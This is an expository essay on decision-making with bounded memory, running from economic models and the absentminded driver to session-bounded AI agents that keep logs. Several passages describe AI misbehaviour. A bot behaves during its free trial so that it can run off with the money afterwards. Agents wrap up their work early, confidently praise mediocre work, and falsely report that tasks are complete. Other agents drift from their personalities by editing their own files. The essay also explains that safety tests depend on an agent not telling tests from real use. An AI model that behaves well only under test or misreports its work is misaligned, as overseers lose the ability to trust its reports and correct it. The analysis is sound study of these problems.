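Economists have studied what an agent with a fixed-size memory should keep when evidence arrives one piece at a time. In Wilson's *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014), the agent has to choose between two acts, and which is better depends on a fact it can't observe directly. It sees one signal per period, and each period there is a fixed chance that it has to act. Between periods, it can remember only which of a few memory states it is in. Wilson treats this as a game of imperfect recall in which a separate player controls each memory state in each period. This is in effect Aumann, Hart and Perry's approach, applied to writing notes as well as to the final act.

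An urn contains either 60 percent red balls or 60 percent blue ones, with equal probability. An agent repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, until it unexpectedly has to guess the majority colour. If it could count the balls of each colour over many draws, it would almost always be right. If it has only three memory states, a good way to use them is to label them "red", "unsure" and "blue" and move one step towards the colour of each ball drawn. Over a long run, the agent is then right about 63 percent of the time.

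It can do better if, once it reaches "red" or "blue", it ignores each ball of the other colour with a 99 percent chance. It then spends almost no time unsure and is right about 69 percent of the time. With or without this rule, it spends 2.25 times as long at the right end as at the wrong one. This ratio is (0.6/0.4)², with one factor for each step between the ends. The rule helps only by cutting the time it spends in the middle, where it has to guess. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover found in 1970 that the best small memories randomise at the ends in this way.

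The agent should also ignore weak evidence. Suppose half the balls are large and half are small, and only 52 percent of the small ones are in the majority colour. If the agent moves on every ball, each step is worth a factor of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27, and it is right about 62 percent of the time. If it ignores the small balls, each step is again worth 1.5 and it gets back to 69 percent. It has to wait longer for each useful ball, but that matters very little when the run is long.

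According to Hu's summary of Wilson's results, when the agent expects to wait a very long time before acting, the best memory of a given size reacts only to the most informative signal in each direction. It also moves only one step at a time, even if the strongest signal for one side is much more informative than the strongest for the other.

Wilson concludes that the best use of a small memory can explain several biases, including confirmation bias and the polarisation of beliefs. In the urn example, an agent that has settled on "red" ignores nearly all the blue balls it sees. If another agent has settled on "blue", the two can watch the same draws for a long time without either changing its mind. Such behaviour can be the best an agent with little memory can do, though people may have the same biases for other reasons.

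Wilson's *Supplement to "Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing"* (2014) proves that each extra memory state raises the best payoff, under a condition that holds if the agent is unlikely to have to act soon. The best possible accuracy with the urn is 60 percent for two memory states, 69 for three, 77 for four and 84 for five.

Hu examines a case in which the agent may have to act soon but one kind of signal is decisive. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A faulty one breaks down on one day in ten, and a sound one never does. A buyer will accept the machine only when the odds that it is sound reach 3 to 1. Each day without a breakdown multiplies the odds by 10/9, so he needs 11 good days in a row. A single breakdown proves the machine is faulty. He therefore needs 13 memory states, which fit into four bits, and with these he does as well as someone who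 remembers everything. If he has fewer, and the starting odds are not too low, Hu shows that he should count a good day only with some probability. Chance makes up for missing memory here, as it does when a coin replaces a clock in the game with L and R.

Suppose that sound machines also break down, but extremely rarely. Hu proves that if the decisive signal is strong enough, the best small memory still treats it as final. The buyer may then reject a sound machine after one breakdown, however many good days follow. Hu calls this information stubbornness. It conflicts with Wilson's result that the memory should move one step at a time, because Wilson holds the strength of the signals fixed and makes the wait very long, while Hu holds the expected wait fixed and makes one signal very strong. So what a small memory should keep depends on how long the agent has to wait as well as on the evidence.

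### When the facts themselves change

Old evidence about the urn is as good as new because the urn never changes. *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World* (Monte and Said, 2013) models a firm that decides each period whether to produce, when demand can switch between high and low. Let α be the chance that demand switches from one period to the next, and γ the chance that a sales figure correctly indicates demand. If α is at least γ(1 − γ), one bit recording whether the latest sales figure indicated high or low demand does as well as unlimited memory.

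For example, suppose sales are right 90 percent of the time and demand switches one period in ten. The threshold is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the condition holds. Even after a very long run of good sales, the firm can't be more than about 89 percent sure that demand will be high next period, or odds of 8 to 1, since demand may have switched. One bad figure shifts the odds by a factor of 9 toward low demand, which is enough to change the firm's mind, so the firm doesn't need to remember anything earlier. It makes the right choice in 82 percent of periods.

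If sales figures were right only 60 percent of the time, demand would have to switch in nearly one out of every four periods for one bit to be enough. Memory is therefore most valuable when signals are noisy and the world is fairly stable.

Monte and Said also find that the best two-state memory records only the last signal and never randomises. A third state helps if demand is stable enough, and the best memory then randomises at the ends, as it does for the urn. If demand is less stable, the firm does best to leave the third state unused, and it could do worse with three states than with two if it had to use them all.

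Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2020), in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, replace the fixed number of memory states with a penalty that grows with the precision of memory. A forecaster watches a variable that fluctuates around an average she doesn't know. She sees the current value exactly, but has only a noisy record of what she thought before. She chooses the kind of record that best balances the accuracy of her forecasts against the penalty. Without the penalty she would eventually learn the average, but with it her estimate keeps drifting above and below the truth, however long she watches.

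This also makes her overreact to news, because she is always unsure of the average and treats each new value as evidence about it. The effect is greatest when successive values are unrelated. The best forecast for someone who knows the average is then the average itself, so any response to the latest value is a mistake. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues report that the model can roughly reproduce the overreaction that Afrouzi and others measured in a laboratory experiment. Keeping an exact record of the last few values, as some other models assume to explain such behaviour, is not the best use of her memory.

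### A program the driver can overwrite

An order is useful only if the reader obeys it. In the version of the puzzle where the driver's order is a program that drives for him, the program continues with probability 2/3. At each intersection, he can keep it or replace it for the rest of the trip with one that continues with probability 1/3.

As in the earlier calculation, replacing the program seems to be worth 1.8 to a driver on the road and keeping it 1.6, but a driver who replaces it on every trip averages 1 instead of 4/3. The estimate of 1.8 includes a payoff of 3 for a driver who reaches the second intersection with the old program still in place. A driver who always replaces the program never reaches the second intersection with the old one, having already replaced it at the first.

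One reply is that he can work out where he is from the program. If he always replaces the old program when he sees it, then finding it untouched means he is at the first intersection. The new program is worth only 1 there, so he should keep the old one, which is worth at least 4/3.

This reply shows that he shouldn't always replace the program, but it doesn't show that he should always keep it. If he always keeps it, he finds it untouched at both intersections, so he learns nothing about which one he is at. He then assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first, and replacing the program looks better again. Piccione and Rubinstein made a similar objection to Halpern's first-visit rule.

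The difficulty goes away if we count the choice between keeping and replacing as part of the problem from the start. Suppose the driver replaces the old program with probability z whenever he finds it. From the bar, his expected payoff is

4/3 + z/3 − 2z²/3,

which is highest at z = 1/4, where it equals 11/8, or 1.375. At an intersection, a driver who replaces the program one time in four finds keeping and replacing equally good, provided that he treats his choice at the other intersection as fixed. So his plan and his action agree, and he earns slightly more than the 4/3 he could get without the offer. The new program works like a very faint chalk mark. If he installs it at the first intersection and drives on, it makes him more likely to exit at the second.

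The offer to replace the program adds a small amount of memory to the driver's problem, and how much depends on the rules. If he could let the car continue now and leave a program that exits next time, he would get home every night. Piccione and Rubinstein prevent this by having the replacement program control the car at the current intersection too. This supports Halpern's argument that the modeller has to specify whether an agent can switch plans and whether it keeps track of the current one.

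The driver's estimate on the road can also make him refuse a change that would raise his average payoff. Suppose his program continues with probability 4/9, the time-consistent policy, and he can replace it with 2/3. On the road, he estimates that replacing it is worth 1.54 and keeping it is worth 1.64, so he keeps it and averages 32/27, or about 1.19. If he replaced it on every trip, he would average 4/3.

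If the driver expects in the bar that he will always give in and replace 2/3 with 1/3, he should pay up to 1/3 per trip for a lock on the program. If he can stick to replacing it one time in four, the lock would lower his average payoff by 1/24. A driver with reliable chalk doesn't need a lock, because he can see which intersection he is at and so wants to do what he planned.

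## When remembering does harm

A single agent that follows its best plan never loses by remembering more. But remembering more can hurt an agent that deals with other people, because they may treat it differently once they know what it can remember. It can also hurt an agent that doesn't follow its best plan, because extra memory can give it new ways to get stuck on a worse one.

### The bot and the free trial

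Berker and colleagues describe Alice, who is deciding whether to trust an investment bot with a little money. If she walks away, she keeps her money, which is worth 0.1 to her (any small amount would do). If she trusts the bot, it starts with a free trial. If it cheats in the trial, she catches it and ends up with 0.2, including compensation, while the bot gets nothing. If it behaves, it gets control of her money. It can then invest honestly, which is worth 1 to Alice and 2 to the bot, or run off with everything, which is worth 0 to her and 3 to the bot.

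Suppose the bot can't tell the trial from the real thing, so that it is absent-minded like the driver. If it behaves with probability p each time, its expected payoff when Alice trusts it is

2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p².

This increases with p up to p = 1, so the bot always behaves. Unlike the driver, it doesn't want to change its plan when it acts. It thinks it is equally likely to be in the trial or past it, so cheating is worth 1.5 to it and behaving is worth 2. Trusting the bot is worth at least 0.19 to Alice whatever p is, so she trusts it without needing to work this out. She gets 1 and the bot gets 2.

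If the bot instead has perfect recall, it behaves in the trial and takes the money afterwards. Alice expects this and walks away, so she gets 0.1 and the bot gets 0. Berker and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium outcome, and that shrinking Alice's initial sum can bring both players' losses arbitrarily close to total.

If Alice trusted the bot whether or not it remembered, remembering would raise the bot's payoff from 2 to 3. The harm comes entirely from her reaction, so it depends on what she believes about the bot's memory. With these payoffs, she walks away only if she is more than 90 percent sure that it remembers. If walking away were worth 0.5 to her, she would do so if she were more than 50 percent sure.

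The forgetful bot may also cheat if the reward is large enough. Suppose that running off with the money is worth D to it and that there are n trials, all of which look like the real thing. If it starts from perfect behaviour and adds a small chance δ of cheating each time, it loses about 2δ for each trial and gains (D − 2)δ at the end. It therefore behaves for certain only if D is at most 2n + 2. One trial is enough to deter it when D is 4, but it takes four when D is 10.

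Memory can also hurt in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Berker and colleagues cite a 2009 finding by Kevin Waugh and others that solving a more detailed model of such a game can produce worse strategies than solving a coarser one.

### Forgetting where others can see it

Alice will trust a forgetful bot only if she has some reason to believe that it forgets. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, imagine a pill that would give her such a reason. Whoever takes it forgets certain things but remembers taking it, and the other players see him take it.

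The pill can help with a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but once he has seen it, he has it and needn't pay. If the seller refuses to show it, the buyer will pay only what information of average quality is worth. Sellers of good information then leave, the average quality falls, and the market may collapse.

Schlegel and Sun's main example involves a spy selling a list of names. The version here keeps its structure but uses an oil firm, a surveyor and invented payoffs. The firm will drill in either the north or the south half of a field, and striking oil is worth 10 to it. The surveyor knows which of four equally likely cases is true: oil in the north, oil in the south, no oil but mineral A, or no oil but mineral B. The firm has no use for the minerals, but another company would pay the surveyor 3 to learn which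 one is there.

Suppose the surveyor asks the firm for 4. Without the pill, the firm could read the report, refuse to pay and drill in the right place, so the surveyor doesn't show it. The firm drills without seeing it and averages 2.5, and the surveyor averages 1.5 from selling news of the minerals.

With the pill, the firm can pay the 4 to a third party, read the report, and then either keep it or take the pill and get its money back. If there is oil, keeping the report is worth 6, while forgetting it and tossing a coin is worth 5, so the firm buys. If there is no oil, the firm takes the pill, and the surveyor sells to the other company. The firm now averages 3 and the surveyor 3.5.

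The firm still remembers refusing, and can infer from this that there was no oil. The example includes the two mineral cases to make this inference useless. But the firm could adopt a rule of drilling in the north whenever it finds that it has taken the pill. If the report then places the oil in the north, the firm can refuse, forget, and strike oil without paying. The rule replaces the erased fact, just as always parking upstairs replaces the memory of where the car is. Under this rule the firm averages 4 and the surveyor only 2.5. A careful surveyor would therefore insist that a firm that refuses draw its drilling site by lot.

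### What makes forgetting believable

Unlike a person, a program can forget on demand by deleting a file, but it is hard to convince others that nobody kept a copy. Schlegel and Sun rely on trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a processor. An AI model inside one could read the surveyor's report and return only its decision, after which the environment would delete everything else.

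This works only if nobody outside the sealed area, including the computer's owner, can read or tamper with the code or data inside it. The other party must also be able to check remotely, by cryptographic means, which code is running.

Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that the first of these conditions can fail. Researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by timing the processor's cache, exploiting the way it computes ahead, and watching which parts of memory it uses. Some defences exist, and the slowdown is small, at most 7 percent in one test on NVIDIA chips. Even with perfect hardware, the parties have to check that the code deletes what it should and that the decision it returns doesn't reveal too much.

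### Forgetting instead of promising

Schlegel and Sun also show that a seller may want to forget his customers. They credit the example to Wei Dai, who also wrote the forum post on the driver. A shopkeeper sees the same customer on two days and can sell him one item each day. The item is worth the same to the customer on both days, but the shopkeeper knows only that this value is between 0 and 1.

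If the shopkeeper remembers, he charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second day he charges 0.6 if the customer bought on the first, and 0.3 again if he didn't. The customer expects this, so he buys on the first day only if the item is worth at least 0.6 to him. A customer who values it at 0.5 turns down a price of 0.3 to keep the second day's price at 0.3. The shopkeeper earns an average of 0.45 in total over the two days. If the shopkeeper forgets the customer overnight, and the customer knows this, he charges 0.5 on both days and earns an average of 0.5 in total.

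The shopkeeper could earn the same without forgetting if he promised in advance to ignore what he learned and the customer believed him. Unlike in Alice's case, the other side loses, because the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25.

Sometimes forgetting helps only if several people do it together. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a gang extorts a different business each day and kills any owner who offers too little, so that later owners will be afraid to do the same. If only one owner forgets the gang's reputation and makes a low offer, the gang kills him because the other owners will still hear of it. But if all the owners forget together while the gang watches, killing one no longer frightens the others. There is then an equilibrium in which owners offer little and the gang accepts.

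### A worse plan that memory makes possible

More surprisingly, Berker and colleagues find that perfect recall can also lead to a worse result for an agent acting alone. In a story adapted from their example, a commuter takes either the train or the bus. Either way, she reaches a ticket barrier, where she can choose whether to show her pass. If she shows it, the day is worth 10 by train and 1 by bus. If she doesn't, the guard turns her back and the day is worth 0.

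Suppose that at the barrier she has forgotten how she came. Showing the pass is better whichever way she came, so she shows it. Since she will show it, she should take the train. No other plan is an equilibrium, whether she reasons causally or evidentially.

If she remembers how she came, she can have a different rule for each barrier. Taking the train and showing her pass is still best. But she could also plan to take the bus and show her pass, but not show it if she came by train. Given that rule, the train is worth 0 to her and the bus 1, so she takes the bus. Because she never takes the train, changing what she would do at the train barrier wouldn't raise her average payoff. So she can be stuck with a payoff of 1, since she would have to change both her route and her rule for the train barrier to do better.

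The plan fails the test of time consistency because that test lets her revise both choices at once. Berker and colleagues instead tighten the definition of equilibrium. Their refinement considers versions of the agent who take every available action with at least some small probability. At each information set, it divides the gain from switching by the probability of getting there, and it requires this ratio to approach zero as the minimum probability does.

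If the commuter takes the train by mistake with probability δ, showing her pass there raises her average payoff by 10δ. Dividing this gain by δ gives 10, however small δ is, so her rule for the train barrier fails. She has to show her pass there, which removes her reason to take the bus. The refinement still allows foolish rules that make no difference. She can take the train while intending not to show her pass if she came by bus, because she behaves just like someone with a sensible rule for the bus.

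Lambert and colleagues first introduced a refinement of this kind for causal equilibria, and Berker and colleagues later added one for evidential equilibria. For a single agent with perfect recall, either refinement leaves only the best plans.

With partial memory, a bad plan may survive. Berker and colleagues give an example, and the garage without the sign can show the same thing. Parking and looking on the upper level is worth 10, doing both on the lower level is worth 7, and a mismatch is worth 0. If the woman can't tell morning from evening, she has a single information set, and if she reasons as an evidential halfer, her only equilibrium is always to choose the upper level. If she then gets a watch, she knows the time of day but not where she parked. Choosing the lower level both times becomes an equilibrium, and the refinement can't remove it because she really does make both choices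 every day, so the watch can make her worse off. If she also remembers where she parked, the refinement leaves only the plan worth 10.

### Notes that nobody reads

An agent's notes depend on a similar agreement with itself. Suppose an agent sees a card that is equally likely to be red or blue. It can write a tick or a cross on a slip of paper before it forgets the card. Later it gets a payoff of 1 if it names the colour correctly.

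Let x be the amount by which a tick is likelier after a red card than after a blue one. Let y be the amount by which the agent is likelier to name red when it reads a tick than when it reads a cross. Both range from −1 to 1, and the expected payoff is

1/2 + xy/2.

If the agent writes its marks at random and ignores them when it reads them, x and y are both 0 and it is right half the time. Changing only how it writes or only how it reads doesn't improve this. If it writes and reads with the same code, it is always right. But if it writes a tick for red and later reads a tick as blue, then x = 1 and y = −1, and it is always wrong, so it would do better without the note.

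This trap is weak when making marks doesn't reduce the payoff. If the writer favours ticks for red cards even slightly, say x = 0.1, the reader does best to trust the marks completely, and the writer then does best to make them fully reliable.

The trap is much harder to escape if writing lowers the agent's payoff. Suppose a tick reduces the payoff by 0.1 and a blank slip doesn't. Let y now be how much a tick raises the chance of success after a red card, compared with a blank slip. Ticking is worthwhile only if y is more than 0.1. If the reader ignores ticks, the writer has no reason to make them, and if the writer never makes them, the reader loses nothing by ignoring them. The agent's expected payoff stays at 0.5, although it could be 0.95 if the agent ticked red cards and trusted the ticks.

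The refinement doesn't rule this out. If accidental ticks are equally likely after either colour, they are no evidence about the card, and the reader can reasonably keep ignoring them. The guarantee for perfect recall doesn't apply either, because the agent can use its memory only when it both writes notes and reads them.

The driver's chalk is different. Suppose he never draws a cross and would ignore one if he saw it. He averages 4/3 and gains nothing by changing only one of these habits. But if he always sets out with a clean dashboard, a cross can appear there only after he has passed an intersection, so he should exit if he sees one, even if he drew it by accident. If he would do that, drawing a cross and driving on has an expected payoff of 2.8 at an intersection, compared with 1.6 for his old plan. The refinement therefore rules out the habit of ignoring a cross.

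A tick needs a prior agreement about its meaning, unlike a mark that can come about in only one way. A note in ordinary words falls between the two, because a reader who finds "the card was red" will probably believe it even without an agreement. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance can decide then what its marks will mean. Otherwise it may have to learn their meaning by trial and error, as Huck and Müller's fixed pairs learned who would exit and who would continue.

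### Knowing more at some points than at others

A driver can also do badly because he knows more in some places than in others. Board uses such drivers to show that a planning-optimal policy may not be action-optimal, and that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less. The two examples below, which are not Board's, show how each can happen.

Suppose the driver on the usual road, with payoffs of 0, 4 and 1, recognises the first intersection when he is there, but at the second thinks he could be at either. In the bar, his best plan is to continue when he is sure and exit when he is unsure, which gets him home every time. But when he reaches the second intersection, he gives probability 1/2 to being at each. Exiting is worth 2 to him. Continuing is worth 2.5, because if this is the first intersection he will exit at the next one and get 4. So he wants to abandon a plan that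 always works. The only policy he would be content with is to continue a third of the time when unsure, which averages 3.

He is still better off than the driver who recognises nothing and averages 4/3. But knowing more can be worse. Suppose a driver passes three roadside stalls on every trip. Stopping at the first or the third loses him 2, and stopping at the second gains him 3. If he can't tell them apart, each stop loses him 1/3 on average, so he never stops and gets 0.

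Now suppose he recognises the second stall when he is there. At the first he knows only that he isn't at the third, and at the third only that he isn't at the first. He knows more at every stall than before. But at the first he thinks he is equally likely to be at the first or the second, so stopping seems worth 0.5. The same happens at the third. He stops at all three stalls and loses 1 per trip.

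His best plan is no worse than before. In the bar, he could decide to stop only at a stall he recognises as the second, and he would gain 3 per trip. On the road, he goes wrong by overlooking that he would recognise the second stall if he were there. Whenever he is unsure, he must be at one of the others and should drive on.

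## AI agents that work in sessions

The driver without chalk is an invented case, but many AI agents work in similar conditions. These agents are programs that repeatedly run a language model, carry out the actions it chooses, such as searching files or sending messages, and show it the results. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so developers often split a long job over several sessions. The main difficulty, according to engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, quoted in VentureBeat, is that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Such an agent is session-bounded, meaning that only what it has written down carries over.

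### Which part plays which role

The terms used for the driver fit a session-bounded agent fairly directly.

| In the decision problem | In the agent |
|---|---|
| The policy the agent remembers | The model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the instructions that load at the start of every session |
| Recall | The text in the context window |
| Notes | Files that outlast the session |
| A fresh coin toss | The random draw by which the model picks its next words |
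| An information set | All the moments at which the context window holds the same text |

The last row holds because the model's output depends only on its weights, its input text and the random draw. If the model receives the same text at two different moments, it gives each action the same probability both times. An agent is absent-minded if it can receive the same text twice during one job, and a date at the top of each session can be enough to prevent this.

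The weights largely address Halpern and Pass's worry about agents that forget their policy, but the standing instructions are less dependable. Anthropic describes the standing instructions for its coding agent, Claude Code, as "context, not enforced configuration", and warns that if two of them conflict, the model may follow either. A developer may also switch to a newer model halfway through a job, so the model that reads the notes has a different policy from the one that wrote them.

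An agent can also lose information within a session. When the context window fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost.

### What developers tell agents to write down

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that Claude can read and edit in any session. When a developer switches the tool on, the system adds an instruction to check the directory before doing anything else and to record progress. The instruction includes the warning "ASSUME INTERRUPTION: Your context window might be reset at any moment".

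For software projects, Anthropic recommends a more deliberate routine. The first session sets up a progress log, a checklist of the features to build and a pointer to any start-up script. Each later session begins by reading these files, works on one feature at a time, and updates the log before it ends. The log contains facts (what the agent has finished) and orders (what it should do next).

Claude Code also writes notes on its own initiative. It skips anything it could work out again from the code and records things like a deadline or a correction from the user. Similarly, an agent with a-loss recall can forget its own acts without harm because it can work them out again.

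Developers can partly choose where one session ends and the next begins. An engineer at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it judged to be its context limit. Summarising the conversation didn't fix this, but clearing the context and restarting from a handoff file did. The next model, Opus 4.5, mostly didn't stop early, so he dropped the resets and ran the whole job as one continuous session.

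### An invoice over three sessions

Suppose an agent has to bill a client once for a job that takes three sessions, one a day. The client signs off on the work on the first evening, so an invoice sent in the first session is too early. The payoff is 1 if the agent sends exactly one invoice, in the second or third session, and 0 otherwise. The example is invented, and its numbers come from the same tests as the driver's.

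Without a log, every session opens with the same text, so the agent can only send the invoice with some probability p each time. It has to hold back in the first session and then send in exactly one of the other two, which has probability

2p(1 − p)².

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 8/27, or about 0.30.

All three sessions take place whatever the agent does, so in any session it assigns probability 1/3 to being in each of the three. If it reconsiders its policy for the current session and all later ones, it prefers to send with probability 4/9, because holding back matters most in the first session and the agent thinks that session is probably over. Like the driver, it would abandon its best plan partway through, and if it did this on every job, it would succeed only 27 percent of the time.

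Suppose each session now ends by logging its number and whether the invoice has gone out. The first session finds an empty log and waits, the second sends the invoice, and the third reads that the invoice has been sent. The agent always succeeds, so the value of recall is 27/8. Its plan and its action also agree, because each session is now a separate information set.

This agreement depends on the example's assumptions that the log contains what matters, that it reaches the next session, and that the agent trusts it the right amount. The example also assumes that the sessions run one after another and pursue the same goal.

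### What the log has to contain

An accurate log can still leave out the important part. The table compares logs for the invoice. Its last column shows what the agent would prefer if it reconsidered during a session.

| What a session finds in the log | Best plan | Chance of success | Switch that looks best during a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Send with probability 1/3 | 0.30 | to 0.44 |
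| Whether the invoice has gone out | If not, send with probability 0.42 | 0.38 | to 0.68 |
| The number of the session | Send in the second | 1 | none |

An agent that logs only whether it has sent the invoice won't send it twice, but it still doesn't know what day it is. It does better than with no log, yet it has a stronger incentive to deviate from its plan. If it deviated every time, its chance of success would be 0.28, slightly lower than under the best plan with no log.

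Schlegel and Sun cite a result by Klaus Ritzberger that explains the difference. Perfect recall consists of three independent abilities: never forgetting what one did, never forgetting what one knew, and being able to tell past, present and future apart. Logging the session number restores only the last ability, but the agent can work out the rest from its plan. For example, if this is the third session, it must have sent the invoice yesterday.

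But the plan can't include what a session will observe. If the client might sign off on either of the first two evenings, and only the second session sees the message, that session has to write it down for later sessions.

### A session that stops halfway

The inference from plan to act also fails if something interrupts the session. Suppose the second session crashes around the time it sends the invoice. If it writes "sent" only after sending, a crash between the two steps leaves no record, and the third session sends a second invoice. If it writes "sent" first, a crash between the steps leaves a false record, and the client never gets the invoice.

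The third session could check the billing service before sending again. This works if the service has already dealt with the earlier request, but Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that it can't work in general. Until a delayed request takes effect, the agent sees an error and no invoice on the service's list, just as it would if the request had never arrived. If the request never arrived, the agent can finish the job only by sending again. So it will also send again when the request is merely delayed, and if the delay is long enough, both invoices go out. The agent never knew whether the request had arrived, so it has forgotten nothing, and no log of its own could tell it.

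In Li's tests of nine recent models, the strongest ones repeated an action in 0.5 percent of cases when checking could show that it had worked, but in 56 percent of cases when the original request was still on its way.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request so that the service carries it out at most once. The second session writes "sending the invoice under key 4071" in the log and then sends it. If the third session finds this line but no confirmation, it sends the invoice again under the same key. Li proves that this is safe whether the first request was lost, succeeded or is still on its way. When every action in the tests accepted a key, the rate of duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent.

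An agent has to reuse the same key when it retries an operation, so it should record the key in its log. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents whose code had failed after some of its actions had already taken effect. They estimate that about a quarter of the recoveries did harm, and that two thirds of the harmful ones repeated an action. In a small pilot, they asked a model to label its own operations, but this didn't measurably help because the model gave the same operation a new label when it tried again.

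Logging past actions and refusing any exact repeat is not enough. In 30 of the cases Trofimov and Novikov examined, this rule would also have blocked actions the task required, such as putting a product back into a shopping cart after emptying it.

### Logs that get lost

Later sessions can also miss a note that the agent has saved. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to its own notes. According to Anthropic, text past the limit stays in the file, and the agent gets a message to shorten the index. If it ignores the message and keeps adding lines at the end, later sessions don't see the newest entries. The notes also stay on one machine, so a session on another computer doesn't have them.

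The harm from losing a log depends on what the agent does when it finds the log empty. Suppose the log has a one in ten chance of vanishing between sessions, independently each time. The agent waits if the log is empty, sends the invoice if the log shows that it waited in the previous session, and otherwise does nothing. If the log vanishes only after the first session, the agent waits in the second and sends in the third. If it vanishes only after the second, the agent waits in the third as if it were the first, which is harmless because the invoice has already gone out. The agent fails only if the log vanishes both times, so it succeeds 99 percent of the time. It also has no reason to change its plan when it finds an empty log, just like the driver whose chalk sometimes rubbed off.

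If the agent instead sent the invoice whenever it found no record of one, it would do so in the first session every time.

### How far to believe a note

An agent that ignores its log has to guess what it has already done, but it can also trust the log too much, especially since it wrote the entries itself. The Anthropic engineer who dropped the resets also found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when it is mediocre. Li's agents reported that they had completed the task in 90 percent of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. This is presumably why Anthropic advises agents to mark a feature as complete only after testing it end to end.

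The worse it would be to act wrongly than to wrongly do nothing, the more doubt an agent should have before acting. Suppose the third session finds the entry "invoice sent", can't check it, and has no key that would prevent a duplicate. If a second invoice would be as bad as none, the session should send another only if the entry is more likely to be false than true. If a second invoice would be nine times as bad, the chance that the entry is false should be above 90 percent.

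False notes can be hard to get rid of, because an agent that believes something is impossible won't try it. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) had coding agents control a body on a simulated island for thirty hours. Every hour they cleared the agent's context and restored the island, and only the agent's files carried over. One agent recorded as fact that it couldn't put down a certain rock, and discovered its mistake only when it happened to try again from a greater height. Cloos and colleagues also found that deleting a false belief from an agent's notes improved its performance on later tasks.

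One way to keep such errors correctable is to store uncertainty along with the belief. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes a system that keeps several candidate beliefs instead of a single conclusion and gives the agent all of them when it looks something up. More simply, Claude Code dates each note it writes, so the reader can at least see how old the information is.

Deleting a note doesn't always undo its effects. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's current plans and commitments may already depend on the information it removes.

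### Copies and restarts

Even a complete and reliable log passes information only from earlier sessions to later ones, but developers can also run several copies of an agent at the same time. Anthropic's tools let a developer fork a session, which creates a copy with the same conversation so far. Anthropic warns that forking doesn't copy the files, so both sessions act on the same ones.

Suppose someone forks the billing agent in the second session, just before it sends the invoice. Both copies have read the same log, and both send the invoice. We can draw this as a tree in which one copy moves first and the other moves second without seeing what the first did. The two decision points lie on the same path and in the same information set, so the pair counts as one absent-minded agent, although neither copy has forgotten anything. Tewolde and colleagues describe highly distributed agents in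 the same way, because one part may have to act before it learns what happened at another part.

If two copies of an agent need to send exactly one invoice between them and nothing distinguishes them, the best they can do is for each to send it with probability 1/2, which works half the time. Copies of Claude Code that work on the same project on one machine share a directory of notes, and running sessions can also message each other. Notes alone don't solve the problem, because both copies may look for a note before either has written one.

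The copies need something decided before they separated, or something outside them that handles their requests one at a time. If the agent chose the invoice's key before the fork, both copies send the invoice under that key and the service issues it only once. The developer can also tell one copy to send the invoice and the other to wait, which resembles the division of roles that Huck and Müller's fixed pairs settled on.

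Restarting an agent from a saved state causes a different problem, because its notes may revert too. Claude Code can rewind a session to an earlier point. According to Anthropic, this restores the conversation and the files the agent changed with its editing tools, but not files it changed by running other commands. It also can't undo actions on remote systems. So if a user rewinds the billing agent to a point before it sent the invoice, the log no longer mentions the invoice, though the client has it. The agent sees what it saw the first time, so it sends a second invoice.

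A note can help here if it is stored somewhere the rewind doesn't reach, such as the billing service's records. Resuming an interrupted session without rewinding it is safer because the conversation stays as it was. According to Anthropic, Claude Code doesn't automatically repeat an action that was under way when the program stopped, so the agent can check whether the action took effect before trying it again.

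Developers sometimes restart an agent so that it can't tell whether it is being tested. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a safety test in a simulated environment is informative only if the agent can't distinguish the simulation from real use, which also requires it to forget any earlier simulations. Suppose a developer runs an agent from the same saved state ten times, nine of them as tests. An agent that gives each run equal weight then assigns probability 1/10 to being in real use. Passing notes between runs would defeat the purpose of restarting the agent. Like the absentminded driver, the agent still has to work out where it is and how much its choice determines.

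### Sessions with different goals

If each session cares only about what it finishes itself, the billing agent makes mistakes even with a perfect log. The first session knows that it is the first and that the client hasn't signed off, but it sends an invoice anyway because it gets credit only for an invoice it sends. The man who skipped his run showed the same inconsistency of taste.

An agent's goals can change between sessions because they partly depend on files. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen agents that posted on a social network for AI agents for a week, in about 400 sessions each. Every session began by loading the same set of files. When the researchers changed only the file that described an agent's personality, the average length of its posts and comments ranged from 9 to 261 words. They didn't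 let the agents edit this file, because other agents that could edit theirs had drifted from their original personalities.

Ordinary notes can have a similar effect. Seth Herd argues in a 2025 forum post, *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, that new beliefs can change how an agent applies its goals even if the goals stay the same. For example, an agent that is supposed to be helpful and honest to people might conclude that some animals or AIs count as people, and store this as a memory. In every later session, it would then interpret the same instruction differently. Herd thinks it will be difficult to separate this kind of learning from the kind that makes agents useful.

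A developer who worries that a later session will depart from the plan can limit what that session can do. Claude Code lets users install a hook, a command that runs at a fixed point and can block an action whatever the model decides. It works like the lock on the driver's program, or the man's promise to his friend. A hook that blocks invoices until the client has signed off would stop the first session from sending one early, even though that session would still gain by sending it.

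### Why write a note at all

A session benefits from reading notes but not directly from writing them, because the benefit of writing comes after the session ends. The agent has its own reason to write a note only if it values what happens later and expects a later session to use the note.

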